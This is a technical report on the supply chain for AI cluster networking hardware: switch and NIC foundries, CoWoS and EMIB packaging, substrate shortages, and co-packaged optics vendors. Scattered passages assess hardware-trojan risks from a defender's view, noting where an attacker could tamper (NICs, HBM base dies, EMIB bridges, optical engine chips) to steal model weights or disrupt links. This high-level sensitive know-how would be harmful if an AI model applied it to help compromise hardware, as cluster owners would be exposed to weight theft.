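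This arrangement greatly helps an owner who fears a shutdown of the whole cluster, because half of the chips would probably keep working. But it may leave the owner more exposed to theft of model weights. Every accelerator in a training job can hold all or a large part of the weights, so an attacker might need to alter only a few NICs to steal them, and adding a foundry gives the attacker another place to do that.

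A second foundry also receives the chip's full layout. Even without altering the chip, a thief there could sell the layout to a competitor or study it for weaknesses. Some designers would have reason to be wary of Intel, because it sells its own NICs and DPUs. TSMC doesn't sell chips that compete with its customers' products, which is part of what Wei means when he lists customer trust among its advantages.

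If two foundries each made a version of a chip, engineers could send the same traffic through both and compare the results. A trojan added at one foundry would be in only one version, so any unexplained difference would be a warning. The check would miss a trojan activated only by a rare trigger, or one that an insider had put into the hardware code before either foundry received the layout.

Once packaging is also available outside Taiwan, a designer could have TSMC make the same chip in both Arizona and Taiwan, and keep some supply if the island were cut off. Network chips would have to compete with Apple's, AMD's and Nvidia's processors for Arizona wafers, but they need few of them. No other company would receive the design files. But TSMC would still prepare the manufacturing data for both sites, so a corrupt employee with access to that data could alter the chips made in Arizona as easily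 as those made in Tainan.

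## How are these chips packaged, and do they compete with AI accelerators for it?

A die needs a package before it can be soldered to a board. AI accelerators depend on CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining dies on a finely wired layer, and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), both of which are scarce. Most switch ASICs and NICs probably need neither, but they use the same class of substrate as accelerators, and substrates are scarce too. The main exceptions are deep-buffer router chips such as Broadcom's Jericho4, which contain HBM and so very probably need CoWoS or something similar.

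| Chip | Contents of the package | What joins or carries the dies | CoWoS or similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | One die (confirmed) | Organic substrate (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Broadcom Ramon3 | One die (inferred) | Organic substrate (confirmed) | No (inferred) |
| Marvell Teralynx T100, standard version | One die (confirmed plan) | Organic substrate (inferred) | No (inferred) |
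| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Core die and SerDes chiplets (confirmed) | Organic substrate (inferred) | Probably not |
| Nvidia Spectrum-6 | Core die and eight SerDes chiplets (reported) | Not established | Not established |
| Cisco G300 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Broadcom Jericho4 | Several dies and HBM (reported) | Fine-wired layer (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Cisco P200 | Switch silicon and HBM (confirmed) | Fine-wired layer (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

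### One die on an organic substrate

Large network chips usually come in a flip-chip ball grid array package. The assembler turns the die face down and solders it, through thousands of bumps, to an organic substrate made of resin, glass cloth and copper. The bumps are roughly a tenth of a millimeter apart and the solder balls underneath the package are about a millimeter apart, so the wiring in the substrate spreads the connections out.

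Ramon3, the companion chip to Broadcom's Jericho3-AI, shows how large these substrates are. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM88920 StrataDNX™ Ramon3 51.2Tb/s Fabric Element BGA Exploratory Packaging Report* describes a flip-chip package on an organic substrate with more than 9,000 connections. If the balls are one millimeter apart, a square grid of 9,000 would be about 95 millimeters on each side and cover 90 square centimeters. The largest die a lithography machine can print (8.6 square centimeters) would cover less than a tenth of that area.

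Tomahawk 5 has the same bandwidth as Ramon3, and Broadcom put everything on one die without HBM. There are no other dies for a fine-wired layer to connect, so the package is almost certainly the same kind as Ramon3's.

Marvell's August 2026 product brief, *Teralynx® T100 Data Center Switch*, lists three packages for the chip: a standard ball grid array, one with integrated copper cabling that shortens the electrical path to the front panel, and one with optical parts inside. The standard version doesn't use CoWoS, while the other two may involve additional suppliers.

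Marvell also says that other 102.4-terabit switches, unlike the T100, use several dies. If that is true of Cisco's G300, the chip is not the single large die that the Cisco executive's remark about size seemed to suggest. But Marvell is a competitor and may not have had the G300 in mind, and Cisco hasn't described the package, so it is unclear how many dies the G300 has.

NICs usually have much smaller packages. That of Broadcom's Thor Ultra covers only about 7 square centimeters.

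### Several dies on one substrate

Broadcom hasn't said how it connects the core die of Tomahawk 6 to the SerDes chiplets around it. The best clue is that StorageReview and Microwave Journal both say Davisson, the version with built-in optics, uses "advanced substrate-level multi-chip packaging". The shared wording probably comes from Broadcom, so the two articles count as one source. The phrase suggests that the dies sit directly on the substrate, without the layer that CoWoS would put between them. But it is vague and might describe only how Broadcom attaches the optical parts.

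Bandwidth alone wouldn't force Broadcom to use CoWoS, because an ordinary substrate could carry the necessary data. In the 200-gigabit version, each of the four chiplets exchanges 25.6 terabits per second with the core in each direction. If a chiplet occupies one whole side of the core, which can be at most 33 millimeters long, each millimeter has to carry at least 0.8 terabits per second each way. The first version of UCIe, an open standard for links between dies, allowed about 0.9 on ordinary substrates, and later versions are faster, though Broadcom may use a different link.

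Tomahawk 6 is therefore more likely to use an organic substrate than CoWoS. A laboratory could settle the question by cutting through one package and looking for the extra layer of silicon or fine wiring that CoWoS adds.

The number of lanes largely determines the size of the package. ServeTheHome's *The Massive Size of Broadcom Tomahawk 6 102.4T Switch Chips* shows the versions with 100-gigabit and 200-gigabit lanes side by side, and the 100-gigabit package is much larger. Each lane needs four connections, a pair for sending and a pair for receiving, so the 1,024 lanes of the 100-gigabit version need 4,096 connections for data alone, twice as many as the 200-gigabit version. Power and grounding require many additional connections.

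Large packages also bend, because silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius and ordinary circuit-board material by about 15. When a package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the difference in shrinkage across a 30-millimeter die is about 0.07 millimeters, nearly the width of a solder bump. Peter Del Vecchio of Broadcom told Gazettabyte that no package on the market came close to the size needed for more than 1,000 SerDes, and that controlling warpage was one of the problems his team had to solve. Substrate makers reduce the bending with glass cloth that expands very little, one of the materials in short supply.

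### A switch chip beside HBM

HBM requires finer wiring than an ordinary substrate can provide, because each stack has 1,024 closely packed data connections in the HBM3 generation and 2,048 in HBM4. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) explains that designers of switch and accelerator packages can put neighboring dies on a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains wires, or join them with small silicon bridges.

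TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, according to its annual report for 2025. CoWoS-S uses a silicon interposer. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of wiring, and CoWoS-L embeds small pieces of silicon in those layers where the wiring has to be densest. All three also require an organic substrate.

The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* reports that both versions of Jericho4 support HBM and that TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process. TSMC's role is therefore reported rather than only inferred. The evidence is imperfect, because the article's sentence about the process also puts Tomahawk Ultra on 3 nanometers, while a Broadcom executive said it was 5.

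Broadcom hasn't disclosed how much HBM Jericho4 contains, but the older Jericho2 had 8 gigabytes. At Jericho2's full rate of 9.6 terabits per second, 8 gigabytes hold 6.7 milliseconds of traffic, well above the one millisecond that a 100-kilometer link requires. Jericho4's memory has twice the bandwidth of Jericho3-AI's.

Cisco's P200 also contains HBM. Neither company has named its memory supplier or the layer that joins the memory to the switch silicon. CoWoS is the most likely choice because TSMC probably makes both companies' switch dies and offers CoWoS as a service, but an OSAT such as ASE could use its own similar method.

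Choosing a scheduled fabric adds HBM to a building's internal network, because the leaf switches use Jericho chips, which contain it. The switch chips in a Tomahawk network don't need HBM.

An attacker tampering with this memory would most likely put a trojan in the base die under each HBM stack, because that die has logic circuits and every packet stored in the stack passes through it.

### Who makes the packages?

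| Package | Assembly | Substrate | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | An OSAT such as ASE, SPIL or Amkor | A maker such as Ibiden or Unimicron | None |
| Several dies on a substrate | The same OSATs, or TSMC | The same makers | None |
| Switch silicon with HBM | Probably TSMC for the fine-wired layer; TSMC or an OSAT for the rest | The same makers | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| AI accelerator, for comparison | Mostly TSMC, with OSATs for some steps | The same makers | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |

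These are candidates for each type of package, but with few exceptions, no public evidence connects any of them to a particular network chip. Nvidia names SPIL as a packager for the photonic versions of its switches, while Broadcom lists its packagers only for the company as a whole. No public evidence links any substrate maker to the chips in the first table.

There are also fewer independent OSATs than there appear to be, because ASE and SPIL have had the same parent company since 2018. A designer that uses both gets separate factories under one owner. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes Micron as the third major supplier in an HBM market that SK Hynix and Samsung used to dominate. Its evidence comes from an Nvidia accelerator, so it doesn't show which company supplies HBM to Broadcom or Cisco.

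CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", can involve more than one company. TSMC attaches dies to a wafer of interposers and cuts the wafer up, then TSMC or an OSAT mounts the pieces on substrates. Making a Jericho4 could therefore involve TSMC, a memory company, a substrate maker and an OSAT before final test.

### How much CoWoS could network chips use?

James reported in June 2026 that TSMC's CoWoS lines were sold out through 2027. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" when asked about Intel's competing technology (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

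Four weeks later, TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, sounded more relaxed. He said the company hadn't fully met demand but was "getting very close" (TrendForce, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026). TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the previous three years. But TSMC has an interest in reassuring customers who might go to Intel, and Chen still described CoWoS as in short supply in mid-September (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). CoWoS can be sold out while TSMC is close to meeting demand, if customers have reserved all the planned capacity and want only a little more.

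Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity are rough. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, puts it at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. TSMC would have to order equipment well ahead, since it takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

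A TrendForce analyst estimates in 郑 (2026), *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, that Broadcom's share of CoWoS capacity will rise from 13 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026. If total capacity doubled over that period, Broadcom would use about 3.4 times as much as in 2025. The analyst attributes most of Broadcom's use to Google's TPUs, so the increase doesn't show that switch chips have moved to CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs* describes the company's platform for custom accelerators, which uses CoWoS-L and has room for 12 stacks of HBM.

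Deep-buffer routers would need very little packaging capacity by comparison. The Next Platform describes a network of 4,500 Jericho4 chips with 36,000 ports of 3.2 terabits per second. Suppose an operator used it to link sites with a million accelerators, and each Jericho4 needed an interposer of 17 square centimeters, twice the area of the largest die. About 25 of these fit on a wafer, so the network would take 180 wafers, or 0.14 percent of one month's output at 130,000 wafers a month. Even if each router chip had as much HBM as an accelerator, all 4,500 together would use less than half a percent of the accelerators' total.

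A small order can still wait a long time if larger customers have reserved the packaging lines. Nvidia and Broadcom are TSMC's two biggest CoWoS customers, according to the TrendForce analyst, so Broadcom could probably fit Jericho4 into capacity it already has. Cisco doesn't sell large AI accelerators and has less bargaining power, so the P200 could face a longer wait. Neither company has reported a delay for this reason.

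A switch chip that avoids CoWoS can still compete with accelerators for wafers. Tomahawk 6 and Teralynx T100 use 3-nanometer wafers, which are also scarce. *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that the three companies are competing for wafers, packaging, substrates and HBM beyond 2028. The article is about custom AI chips, but Broadcom and Marvell also depend on some of the same factories for their switch chips.

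### The substrate shortage

Accelerators and network chips compete most directly for substrates. Substrate makers build up the fine wiring in layers, separated by an insulating film called ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film). The Japanese company Ajinomoto holds more than 95 percent of the market for this film, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). A buyer who switched substrate makers would therefore probably still depend on Ajinomoto.

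The shortage extends to the glass cloth in the middle of the substrate. The two largest suppliers, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, can't keep up with orders, and *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) lists cloth with low thermal expansion among the scarcest kinds. By June, a lack of one such cloth, T-glass, had disrupted the market for high-end ABF substrates, according to *Nvidia takes PCB material competition upstream as HVLP4 copper foil gap widens* (Wang, 2026). The same article forecast that very smooth copper foil would run short next. Circuit boards for fast signals need this foil, so a shortage could delay a switch even after its main chip is ready.

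Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies have responded by reserving ABF substrate capacity through 2028, Wang (2026) reported in August in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*. Nvidia could use its reservations for network chips as well as GPUs. Smaller switch vendors may find little capacity left. By September, the main constraint was moving from materials to manufacturing equipment, according to Wu (2026) in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*.

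The shortage of substrates and glass cloth very likely affects switch ASICs, NICs and DPUs, because they use the same materials, but none of this coverage names one that shipped late as a result. An analyst said Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the following year, which a substrate shortage, a wafer shortage or strong demand would explain equally well.

In the example cluster of 131,072 accelerators and 3,072 Tomahawk 6 switch chips, the network chips would need about a tenth as much substrate as the accelerators. This estimate assumes that each accelerator and switch package covers 100 square centimeters and each NIC covers 7.3, the figure for Thor Ultra. The accelerators would then need about 1,311 square meters of substrate, the NICs 96 and the switch chips 31. Area is only a rough measure, because a large switch substrate has more layers and is harder to make than a small NIC substrate.

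Buyers are also ordering the same part from several suppliers. He said that manufacturing is harder to control because the suppliers' materials bend and conduct heat differently. Differences between suppliers would also complicate inspection, because two untampered chips with the same part number could have visibly different substrates. An inspector would need a reference sample from each supplier.

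### Intel's EMIB as a second source

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate where two dies meet, instead of an interposer under the whole group of dies. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. SemiAnalysis calls it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerator packages and expects Google's TPU v9 to use it. James calls EMIB "the only credible second source" and reports that SK Hynix is testing it for connecting HBM.

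EMIB could in principle be used to package a deep-buffer router chip. Some of Intel's earlier infrastructure processing units used it to connect their FPGAs to the FPGAs' transceiver dies. No current switch ASIC or router chip from Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell or Nvidia is known to use it. Switching to EMIB would require redesigning the package and probably the edges of the dies, though the wafers could still come from TSMC.

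Lower yield may be a drawback of EMIB-T. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports yields of more than 98 percent for TSMC's largest CoWoS package in production and, citing unnamed reports, about 90 percent for EMIB-T. When assembly fails, the dies and memory inside are usually lost, so a manufacturer needs about 9 percent more parts per working package at 90 percent yield than at 98 percent. A router package would be smaller than the accelerator packages behind these figures, so its yield could be higher.

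EMIB could reduce a buyer's dependence on Taiwan, because Intel's packaging factories are elsewhere. It wouldn't ease the substrate shortage, because it still needs a large ABF substrate, and a more complicated one. It also changes who handles the silicon, because the bridges go into the substrate before the main dies arrive. An attacker at that stage could try to swap in a bridge with hidden circuits. In the finished package, the bridge is underneath the dies, so an inspector would need to X-ray the package or cut it open to see the bridge.

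## What do co-packaged optics add to the list of suppliers?

Most links between racks run over optical fiber, so a switch chip's electrical signals must be converted into light. In most clusters, this is done by a transceiver, a plug-in module that the operator can buy separately from the switch. Co-packaged optics move the conversion into the switch chip's package. The switch vendor then needs suppliers of lasers and fiber parts, while the operator buys fewer transceivers. TSMC makes the photonic chips, which put data onto light and read it back, for Nvidia's switches and almost certainly for Broadcom's newest one.

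### From separate modules to one package

A pluggable transceiver sits in a cage at the front of the switch, 15 to 30 centimeters from the switch ASIC, according to Patel and colleagues. The module contains a laser and a digital signal processor (DSP), which restores the signal after it weakens over that distance. Industry standards fix the module's shape, electrical signals and wavelengths, so an operator can mix modules from several makers and replace a failed one without opening the switch. An operator who no longer trusted one maker could remove all its modules and keep the switches.

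Co-packaged optics place small units called optical engines beside the switch die. Signals travel only a short way through the package, so the engines don't need a DSP. NVIDIA says this cuts signal loss from 22 decibels to 4, which it calls 63 times better signal integrity. The 63 is the 18-decibel difference expressed as a ratio of signal power (10^1.8), so it doesn't mean 63 times fewer errors.

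The packager joins the optical engines and the switch die in one assembly process, so the buyer gets whichever optics the switch vendor chose and has less bargaining power. For a 144-port Nvidia InfiniBand switch, Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers cost $35,000 to $40,000, compared with $72,000 for generic transceivers. If Nvidia adds a 60 percent gross margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics, more than the transceivers would have cost.

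A cluster with photonic switches still needs some pluggable transceivers. Nvidia has shown its photonic InfiniBand switch connected to GB300 racks that use them. In a two-layer network with optical links throughout, a quarter of the link ends are at NICs, so switches with co-packaged optics can replace at most three-quarters of the transceivers.

### The parts and who makes them

Each optical engine contains two chips. The photonic chip holds the modulators that encode data onto light, the detectors that receive light, and the channels that guide it. The electronic chip drives the modulators and amplifies the detectors' weak signals. An external laser module supplies steady light through a fiber, and a connector joins the engine to the fibers that leave the switch.

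| Part or step | Nvidia Quantum-X and Spectrum-X Photonics | Broadcom Bailly | Broadcom Davisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch die | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (confirmed) | TSMC (reported) |
| Electronic chip | TSMC, N6 (reported) | TSMC (inferred), 7 nm (reported) | TSMC (inferred) |
| Photonic chip | TSMC (confirmed), 65 nm (reported) | Not established | TSMC (inferred) |
| Joining the two chips | TSMC's COUPE (confirmed) | SPIL (reported) | TSMC's COUPE (confirmed) |
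| Packaging with the switch die | SPIL (confirmed) | Not established | Not established |
| Laser chips | Lumentum (confirmed for Spectrum-X) | Broadcom (inferred) | Broadcom (inferred) |
| Fiber parts | Browave, Corning, SENKO and TFC (reported) | Not established | Corning (confirmed) |
| Switch assembly | Foxconn (confirmed for Spectrum-X) | Delta and Micas (reported) | Celestica and Micas (reported) |

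An attacker would gain most from compromising the electronic chip, because every bit passes through it in electrical form. The chip has control logic but doesn't need to interpret packets, so an attacker would have to add circuits for that to steal particular data. Disrupting links would be much easier than stealing data.

The photonic chip would be easier to inspect. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) searched electron microscope images for trojans in chips made on 90- to 28-nanometer processes, a range that includes a 65-nanometer photonic chip. An inspector would first have to separate the photonic chip from the electronic one.

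The laser module carries no data, because the photonic chip adds the data after the light arrives. Someone who tampered with the laser could cut or degrade links but couldn't read the traffic from there.

### Nvidia's two photonic switch lines

TSMC builds the optical engines for both Nvidia lines with a process called COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). It makes the electronic chip on N6, a process related to N7, and the photonic chip on a 65-nanometer process, because optical parts gain nothing from being smaller. It then bonds the two chips together without solder bumps. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC doesn't package photonic wafers from other foundries, so a designer who chooses COUPE also has to have TSMC make the photonic chips.

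In Quantum-X Photonics, NVIDIA's InfiniBand line, each switch chip has six optical subassemblies with three engines each, so a four-chip switch has 72 engines. The subassemblies connect to the package through sockets, which means a security team could remove one for examination without destroying the switch chip.

The engines in Spectrum-X Photonics, the Ethernet line, have twice the bandwidth and are soldered directly to the package substrate. Nvidia counts 32 engines per package. Patel and colleagues count 36, including four spares in case an engine fails, because soldered engines are hard to replace. If each engine had a 1 percent chance of failing during assembly, only 70 percent of packages would have all 36 working. The spares let Nvidia sell many of the packages with failed engines.

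A Spectrum-X package holds at least 81 dies, counting nine in the switch itself and two in each engine, on a substrate 110 millimeters on each side. Patel and colleagues describe the last assembly step, mounting the switch dies and their interposer on that substrate, as part of CoWoS. If that is right, the photonic version of Spectrum-6 competes with accelerators for CoWoS capacity.

Nvidia has disclosed more manufacturing details for Spectrum-X Photonics than for any of its other network products. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists five companies: TSMC makes the photonics, SPIL packages and tests them, Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC Communication builds the laser modules, and Foxconn assembles the switches. TFC is a Chinese company, based in Suzhou, but the modules it builds carry no data. Nvidia planned to use the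 same laser module in Quantum-X, so Lumentum and TFC probably supply that line too.

NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* also lists TFC as a supplier of fiber parts, along with Browave, SENKO and Corning. A fiber connector carries the data but has no circuits, and an eavesdropper would need extra equipment to divert and record the light. NAND Research calls Lumentum and Coherent the two main suppliers of lasers and optical components and reports that Nvidia made financial commitments to both in March 2026. It isn't clear whether Coherent's lasers are in any switch that Nvidia ships today.

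### Broadcom's move to COUPE

Broadcom's first co-packaged switch, Humboldt, was mostly a test of the technology and carried only half of its 25.6 terabits per second optically. Bailly, the second generation, combines a Tomahawk 5 with eight optical engines of 6.4 terabits per second each. Broadcom made the electronic chip in Humboldt with silicon-germanium but switched to ordinary 7-nanometer CMOS for Bailly, so TSMC probably fabricates the newer chip.

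SPIL assembled Bailly's engines with a fan-out method already common in phones. The packager embeds the electronic chip in molding compound and runs metal columns through the compound to the photonic chip. Patel and colleagues say those columns store too much charge for lanes faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Davisson, the third generation, needs 200-gigabit lanes. Broadcom (2025) confirmed that Davisson's 16 optical engines use TSMC's COUPE technology, and a TSMC executive endorsed the launch. TSMC therefore almost certainly makes Davisson's photonic chips. Nobody has established who made Bailly's, so Broadcom may have moved this work from another foundry, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

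Corning makes complete optical assemblies that run from Davisson's front panel to the chip. The lasers probably come from Broadcom's own factories, although Broadcom hasn't said so for this product.

A large buyer may be able to avoid Broadcom's choice of optics. According to Patel and colleagues, the Japanese company NTT reportedly buys bare Tomahawk 6 dies and builds co-packaged systems with optical engines from other sources. Few cluster owners could do the same, because they would have to arrange the packaging themselves.

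### Marvell and Cisco

Marvell first demonstrated an optical engine for co-packaging in 2024 (Marvell, 2025) and now offers a co-packaged optics version of its Teralynx T100, but it hasn't identified a foundry for the photonic chips. Tower Semiconductor of Israel is a candidate, since CTech's *Marvell and Tower hit 5 million chip milestone in AI networking push* reports that the two companies have shipped more than five million photonic chips. However, those chips go into modules for links between data centers, and a switch package needs a different design.

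Marvell also owns Celestial AI, a start-up that makes optical links for scale-up networks. TSMC made prototypes of Celestial's electronic chips on 5- and 4-nanometer processes, according to Converge Digest. Patel and colleagues expect Celestial's technology to appear first with Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator.

Cisco is still concentrating on pluggable modules. Futuriom's *Cisco Boosts AI Networking Portfolio* (2026) reports that it introduced the G300 alongside 1.6-terabit transceivers and 800-gigabit "linear" ones. A linear module leaves out the DSP but can still be replaced. Patel and colleagues estimate that using linear modules throughout a back-end network would cut transceiver power by 36 percent, so an operator can get part of the power saving and keep its choice of supplier. Martin Lund of Cisco told Techzine that co-packaged optics should be the next major transition, but Cisco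 hasn't said who would make its photonic chips.

Nvidia is backing both co-packaged and pluggable optics. The CODEW's *Networking Watch* (2026) described Cisco and Nvidia in October as working on a pluggable design called USFP, and Broadcom as working on co-packaged optics. It found that a shortage of optical parts was limiting both approaches.

### Power and laser claims

Nvidia says Spectrum-X Photonics needs 5 watts per port, compared with 25 for pluggable transceivers. Broadcom claims a 70 percent reduction in optical power for Davisson. Meta, a Broadcom customer, measured a slightly smaller saving of about 65 percent with Bailly, whose engine and laser used 5.4 watts, compared with about 15 watts for a pluggable 800-gigabit module of the same bandwidth.

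Nvidia's 5-watt figure looks low. Nvidia says each switch replaces 64 transceivers, so each transceiver on a 102.4-terabit switch would carry 1.6 terabits per second. Patel and colleagues' estimate for the optical engines and lasers in Nvidia's InfiniBand switch works out to 8 to 10 watts for that bandwidth. Nvidia may have left the lasers out of its figure, or improved the design since the estimate.

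Even a large cut in optical power barely reduces a cluster's total power use, because accelerators use most of the electricity. Patel and colleagues calculate that co-packaged switches would save about 2 percent of total power in a three-layer network, or 4 percent if the operator can also remove a layer.

Nvidia also claims that co-packaged optics need a quarter as many lasers as pluggable transceivers, because each laser serves four lanes instead of one. A laser module has eight lasers and can supply 32 lanes, so a Spectrum-X switch with 512 lanes uses 16 modules and 128 lasers. The saving would be smaller against some pluggable transceivers, which already share a laser among several lanes. In Nvidia's design, a failed laser takes down four lanes.

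Broadcom supports its reliability claims with a test at Meta in which co-packaged optics ran for a million port-hours without a link flap (a brief loss of connection), according to Converge Digest. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Patel and colleagues report dozens of interruptions a day in clusters with nearly a million pluggable links. At 36 a day, the rate is about 1.5 per million link-hours, so a million-hour test of pluggable links would also record none about 22 percent of the time (e^−1.5) by chance.

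### What was shipping in late 2026

Lambda has used the InfiniBand version since June 2026, in what Nvidia calls the first large-scale deployment of co-packaged optics. Nvidia had begun shipping the Ethernet version by June 3, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia ships TSMC-backed CPO switches to tackle AI data center bottlenecks* (2026). The research firm TrendForce described those shipments as going to "select partners", LEDinside reported, and full production had begun by August. Nvidia lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the first adopters.

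Nvidia hasn't published shipment numbers for its photonic switches. In January, before the Ethernet version had shipped, Patel and colleagues forecast shipments of 10,000 to 15,000 switches in 2026. If all of them were the 144-port model, they could connect 480,000 to 720,000 NICs at 800 gigabits per second in two-layer networks.

Broadcom is shipping Bailly in limited quantities, with help from Delta Electronics and Micas. In October 2025 it announced that it was "now shipping" Davisson, but said in the same announcement that the device was at the sampling stage. There is no clear evidence that Davisson has since reached volume production.

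TrendForce expects the supply of optical engines, photonic chips and advanced packaging to determine how fast co-packaged optics expand. 许 adds in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货，光引擎良率、先进封装产能成关键因素* that AI processors compete for the same kind of packaging, and that only a few suppliers can make optical engines in volume.

### More laser suppliers, fewer photonic foundries

Co-packaging brings laser and fiber companies into the switch's supply chain, although many of them already sold parts for transceivers. No single company controls the fiber parts. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Wiwynn and Ecosystem Partners Advance Co-Packaged Optics for Next-Generation AI Data Centres* (2026) describes one project that included Browave, Corning, FOCI, Molex, SENKO and TE Connectivity. Nvidia and Broadcom use replaceable laser modules, so a switch vendor could qualify a second laser supplier without redesigning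 the package.

Co-packaged optics take business from transceiver makers, the largest of which in 2025 included Innolight and Eoptolink of China, and from the designers of DSPs, mainly Marvell and Broadcom. An operator worried about tampering has fewer firms in the data path to check, but it can no longer replace suspect optics with another company's.

Production of photonic chips is becoming more concentrated. GlobalFoundries and Tower used to be the preferred foundries, while TSMC had little presence. GlobalFoundries and Tower can make the photonic and electronic circuits on one wafer, but the method doesn't work on processes finer than about 35 nanometers, which limits the electronic circuits as lanes get faster. Ayar Labs, a start-up that designs optical engines, used GlobalFoundries for its first two generations and chose TSMC's COUPE for its third. Lightmatter, another start-up, uses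 both COUPE and a GlobalFoundries process.

GlobalFoundries is trying to win this work back. According to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) foundry roadmaps* (Shilov, 2026), the company will make photonic chips for an optical engine even if another foundry makes the electronic chip, and the customer can package the engine beside any switch ASIC. Converge Digest's *Tower Extends Wafer-Bonding Tech to SiPho + SiGe for Data-Center Optics* describes a Tower process that joins separate photonic and electronic chips. Samsung plans to put optical engines into switch packages by 2028. None of these foundries is publicly confirmed as a supplier for a current co-packaged switch from Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell or Cisco.

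For now, the move to TSMC adds limited risk because TSMC already makes the switch ASICs. A shutdown there would stop production of new switches even if another foundry made the photonic chips. TSMC also already has access to the switch die, where an attacker could do more than in an optical engine. The bigger problem is the loss of alternatives, since Nvidia and Broadcom compete but rely on the same process for their newest optical engines.

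COUPE would matter far more if scale-up networks also moved from copper to optical links. A Blackwell GPU has 7.2 terabits per second of NVLink bandwidth, nine times its scale-out bandwidth. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to raise rack bandwidth from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman, a later generation, partly through co-packaged optics.

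## Does choosing Ethernet over InfiniBand, or another vendor, change the dependencies?

Choosing Ethernet over InfiniBand gives a buyer a different switch chip, but if the buyer stays with Nvidia, the known companies behind the network stay the same. Choosing another vendor brings in another chip designer, but TSMC very probably still makes the wafers.

The table compares five networks built from recent chips. Bold type marks an entry known to differ from the Nvidia InfiniBand network in the first column. An entry marked "undisclosed" or "not established" could either differ from that network or match it. The last column uses Amazon as the example of an operator with its own chips, because its Nitro cards serve as NICs.

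| | Nvidia InfiniBand | Nvidia Ethernet | Broadcom switches, AMD NICs | Cisco switches, Nvidia NICs | Amazon's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch ASIC | Quantum-X800 | **Spectrum-6** | **Tomahawk 6** | **G300** | Not established |
| NIC | ConnectX-9 | ConnectX-9 | **Vulcano** | ConnectX-9 | **Nitro** |
| Switch design house | Nvidia | Nvidia | **Broadcom** | **Cisco** | Not established |
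| NIC design house | Nvidia | Nvidia | **AMD** | Nvidia | **Amazon** |
| Switch design country | Israel (inferred) | Israel (reported) | Not established | Israel (inferred) | Not established |
| NIC design country | Israel (reported) | Israel (reported) | Not established | Israel (reported) | Israel or US (inferred) |
| Switch foundry | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (reported) | TSMC (reported) | Not established |
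| NIC foundry | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) |
| Switch node | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3 nm (confirmed) | 3 nm (reported) | Not established |
| NIC node | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3 nm (reported) | Undisclosed | Not established |
| Packager | SPIL for photonic switches (confirmed), otherwise undisclosed | SPIL for photonic switches (confirmed), otherwise undisclosed | Not established | Not established | Not established |
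| HBM | None known | None known | None known | None known | Not established |
| Optics | Pluggable, or co-packaged with TSMC photonic chips | Pluggable, or co-packaged with TSMC photonic chips | Pluggable, or co-packaged with TSMC photonic chips | **Pluggable** | Not established |

Moving from Nvidia's InfiniBand to its Ethernet changes only the switch ASIC. The two switch chips have separate masks, but Nvidia designs both, and the same NIC works with either.

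A buyer who combines Cisco switches with Nvidia NICs adds a second design house but still depends on Nvidia for the chip with the most direct access to model weights. Using Broadcom switches with AMD NICs removes Nvidia from the scale-out network. AMD planned its Vulcano NIC for 2026, but there is no confirmation that it has delivered any. Amazon's column is mostly blank because it isn't clear whose ASICs its switches contain, so for Amazon "own chips" may mean only the NICs.

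None of the five networks is known to use a foundry other than TSMC, but the evidence for individual chips is weaker than the uniform row suggests. For example, IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* also lists the G300 as a 3-nanometer TSMC chip, but it cites a post on X, so the claim stays graded "reported".

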